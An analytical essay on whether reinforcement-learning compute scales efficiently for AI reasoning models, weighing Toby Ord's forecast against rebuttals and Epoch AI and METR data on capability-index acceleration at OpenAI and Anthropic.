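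The falling price helps people who are content with last year's abilities, but a developer at the frontier still pays the high initial price for each advance. Epoch AI concedes that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate larger ones. Ord had partly anticipated this reply. He thinks developers will be able to lengthen answers roughly as fast as efficiency lowers the cost per token, which is more slowly than they did with the first reasoning models.

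Ryan Greenblatt objects to how Ord counts the cost, and in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* he proposes comparing the AI's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose an AI spends $5 on a job a person would do for $100, and its successor spends $50 on a job a person would do for $1,000. The cost per task has risen tenfold, but both models cost 5% as much as a person, and the bigger job is worth more. By this standard, we are paying more for the same kind of work only if that percentage rises. The distinction matters for agents because, according to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord has also argued that the cost of their tasks may be growing faster than the tasks' length.

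The slope may also have become steeper. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny part of the budget, and points to an experiment in which performance rose more than twice as steeply with a better recipe as with GRPO. If the o1 slope doubled, performance would rise as steeply with RL compute as with test-time compute, and raising a score from 20% to 80% would take 100 times the compute instead of 10,000 times. But the experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, and a steeper rise may mean only that a model reaches its ceiling sooner.

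Ord attributed the poor slope to how little a model learns from each FLOP of RL. A commenter on his essay pointed out that a constant inefficiency only shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis. The inefficiency has to grow during training to make the curve shallower.

Longer answers could have this effect. During DeepSeek's RL run, the average answer grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. This would halve the slope. The commenter guessed that matching the gain from 100 times the pre-training compute would take 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute, instead of a million times. A developer could also improve the slope by keeping answers short, which is a second use for Meta's length penalty.

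In a reply, a commenter who appears to be Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong writer on AI compute, accepts that RL may scale worse than pre-training but questions how much this matters. The commenter argues that if developers use both at a similar scale, pre-training still delivers its usual gains, and poor RL scaling just means that RL adds little to the speed of progress. It becomes a problem when natural text runs out, at around 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, and more of the compute has to go to RL.

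The reply also argues that RL teaches skills that are missing from ordinary text, such as how to work in a particular software environment. If RL taught only skills that pre-training could also teach, its best share of compute at 10^28 FLOP might be 5%. Because RL also teaches skills that pre-training can't, a 70% share could be reasonable. Ord's conversion of RL into equivalent pre-training doesn't account for these skills, and neither his AIME slope nor any single benchmark can show their value.

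Nesov expects a slowdown for a different reason: spending on training can't keep growing at its recent pace. By Nesov's account, it had been growing about sixfold every two years, and the industry could keep that up for perhaps two or three more years. Pre-training and RL would then both slow, however well RL scaled with compute.

### Progress since the forecast

Ord thought another tenfold increase in RL compute might bring one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, but that after this, scaling RL further would no longer be cheap. He also expected AI progress to slow, though he said this wasn't his main claim.

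Progress on Epoch AI's public index had not slowed by the summer of 2026. The best score rose by 13 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025. It then rose by 12.2 points to Claude Fable 5 the following June, a rate of 18 points a year. No model released from then until mid-August beat Claude Fable 5, so the rate from GPT-5 Pro to the end of August was about 13.5 points a year.

The forecast of a slowdown therefore looks wrong so far. Ord's argument about how much compute RL needs is harder to judge, because the labs haven't published how much they used for these models. He also assumed that pre-training had stalled, but OpenAI's pre-training loss began falling steeply a few months after he wrote. Better base models could have kept the index rising even if RL had come to need as much compute as he predicted.

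### When the index sped up

According to Epoch AI, the ECI's growth rate nearly doubled in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, but by a smaller 40%, in October 2024. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. OpenAI released its first reasoning models between the two dates.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted later models' results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted these three best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

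On the latest trend lines, reasoning models started nearly 5 ECI points higher in September 2024, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. Developers began using more RL, more test-time compute and long written reasoning within the same few months, so the break doesn't show that RL compute was the cause. Epoch AI also reports that several curves without a sudden break, including ones that accelerate steadily, fitted nearly as well on any single measure.

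A test called WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting that RL training has not focused on. WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected. Still, the three measures that did show acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and RL works best.

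### One speed-up per lab

nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, argued in November 2026 in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration belonged to OpenAI alone. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their progress roughly doubled too. If each lab sped up once, the second break may simply be large-scale RL arriving later at Anthropic.

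Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. The rates below exclude the step from each lab's last non-reasoning model to its first reasoning model. That step added 7.8 points at OpenAI and 7.5 at Anthropic, each within about four months.

| Lab | From | To | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 15 |
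| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 17 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), October 2024 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 22 |

The dates fit nostalgebraist's account. OpenAI's rate barely changed after its first reasoning models, and Anthropic's rose sharply about a year later. But Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025 and got almost the same initial jump from it as OpenAI had. The account is therefore right only if Anthropic kept its RL training small for several more months, and Anthropic hasn't published figures that would confirm this.

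Anthropic's last rate also depends heavily on one model, Claude Fable 5. The rate would be 16 instead of 22 if the period ended with Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found something similar in METR's chart of Anthropic's internal scores. dprkay allowed for a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, which reduced the remaining speed-up to about 1.6 times. A jump that comes with a larger model may be due more to pre-training than to RL.

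METR favours a different cause, which is AI's help with research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help probably explains most of this. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

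A company can move compute from pre-training to RL while its total grows at the usual rate. A late catch-up in RL could therefore be the cause, even if METR is right to be confident that faster growth in training compute isn't. To rule this out, METR would need to show how the split between pre-training and RL changed.

Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, suggests using OpenAI as a comparison. OpenAI's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's, so if AI assistance had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, OpenAI should have gained too. OpenAI's report shows its researchers using far more AI tokens since July 2026, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. This counts somewhat against METR's explanation but isn't decisive, since researchers could make faster progress by choosing better experiments without running more of them.

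### Telling a catch-up from a lasting trend

Scores on an index can rise in a straight line for years while RL spending catches up with pre-training spending. Suppose each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 5 points to the index, and everything else adds 6 points a year. Suppose also that pre-training compute grows fourfold a year, while RL compute starts at 0.16% of pre-training compute and grows 100-fold a year until the two are equal. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as the rest of the budget.

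| Year | RL compute, relative to pre-training | Total gain, catch-up | Total gain, lasting trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 100% | 32 | 32 |
| 3 | 100% | 41 | 48 |
| 4 | 100% | 50 | 64 |

For two years, the index is the same in both cases. Then the catch-up ends and the index's growth falls from 16 points a year to 9, although each tenfold increase in RL compute still adds as many points as before. dprkay suspects that RL's share of training compute is already too high to double again, which is certain at any lab where the share is above half.

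The most direct test would require labs to publish RL compute alongside scores. If a lab's score kept rising as fast after RL's share of compute had stopped growing, a catch-up could not be the explanation. Without those figures, the order in which labs slow down can help distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI scaled up RL first, so it should also slow down first if the gains come from a catch-up. If they come from AI speeding up research, all labs with good coding agents would tend to speed up at around the same time, and the gains should persist.

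OpenAI's scores don't yet settle whether its progress has slowed. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 2.4 points more than GPT-5.5 had eleven weeks earlier. That rate, about 11 points a year, is slower than OpenAI's earlier pace, but each score has a margin of error of 2 or 3 points. And since OpenAI's base models were improving quickly at the time, its gains from RL could have slowed more than its overall gains on the index.
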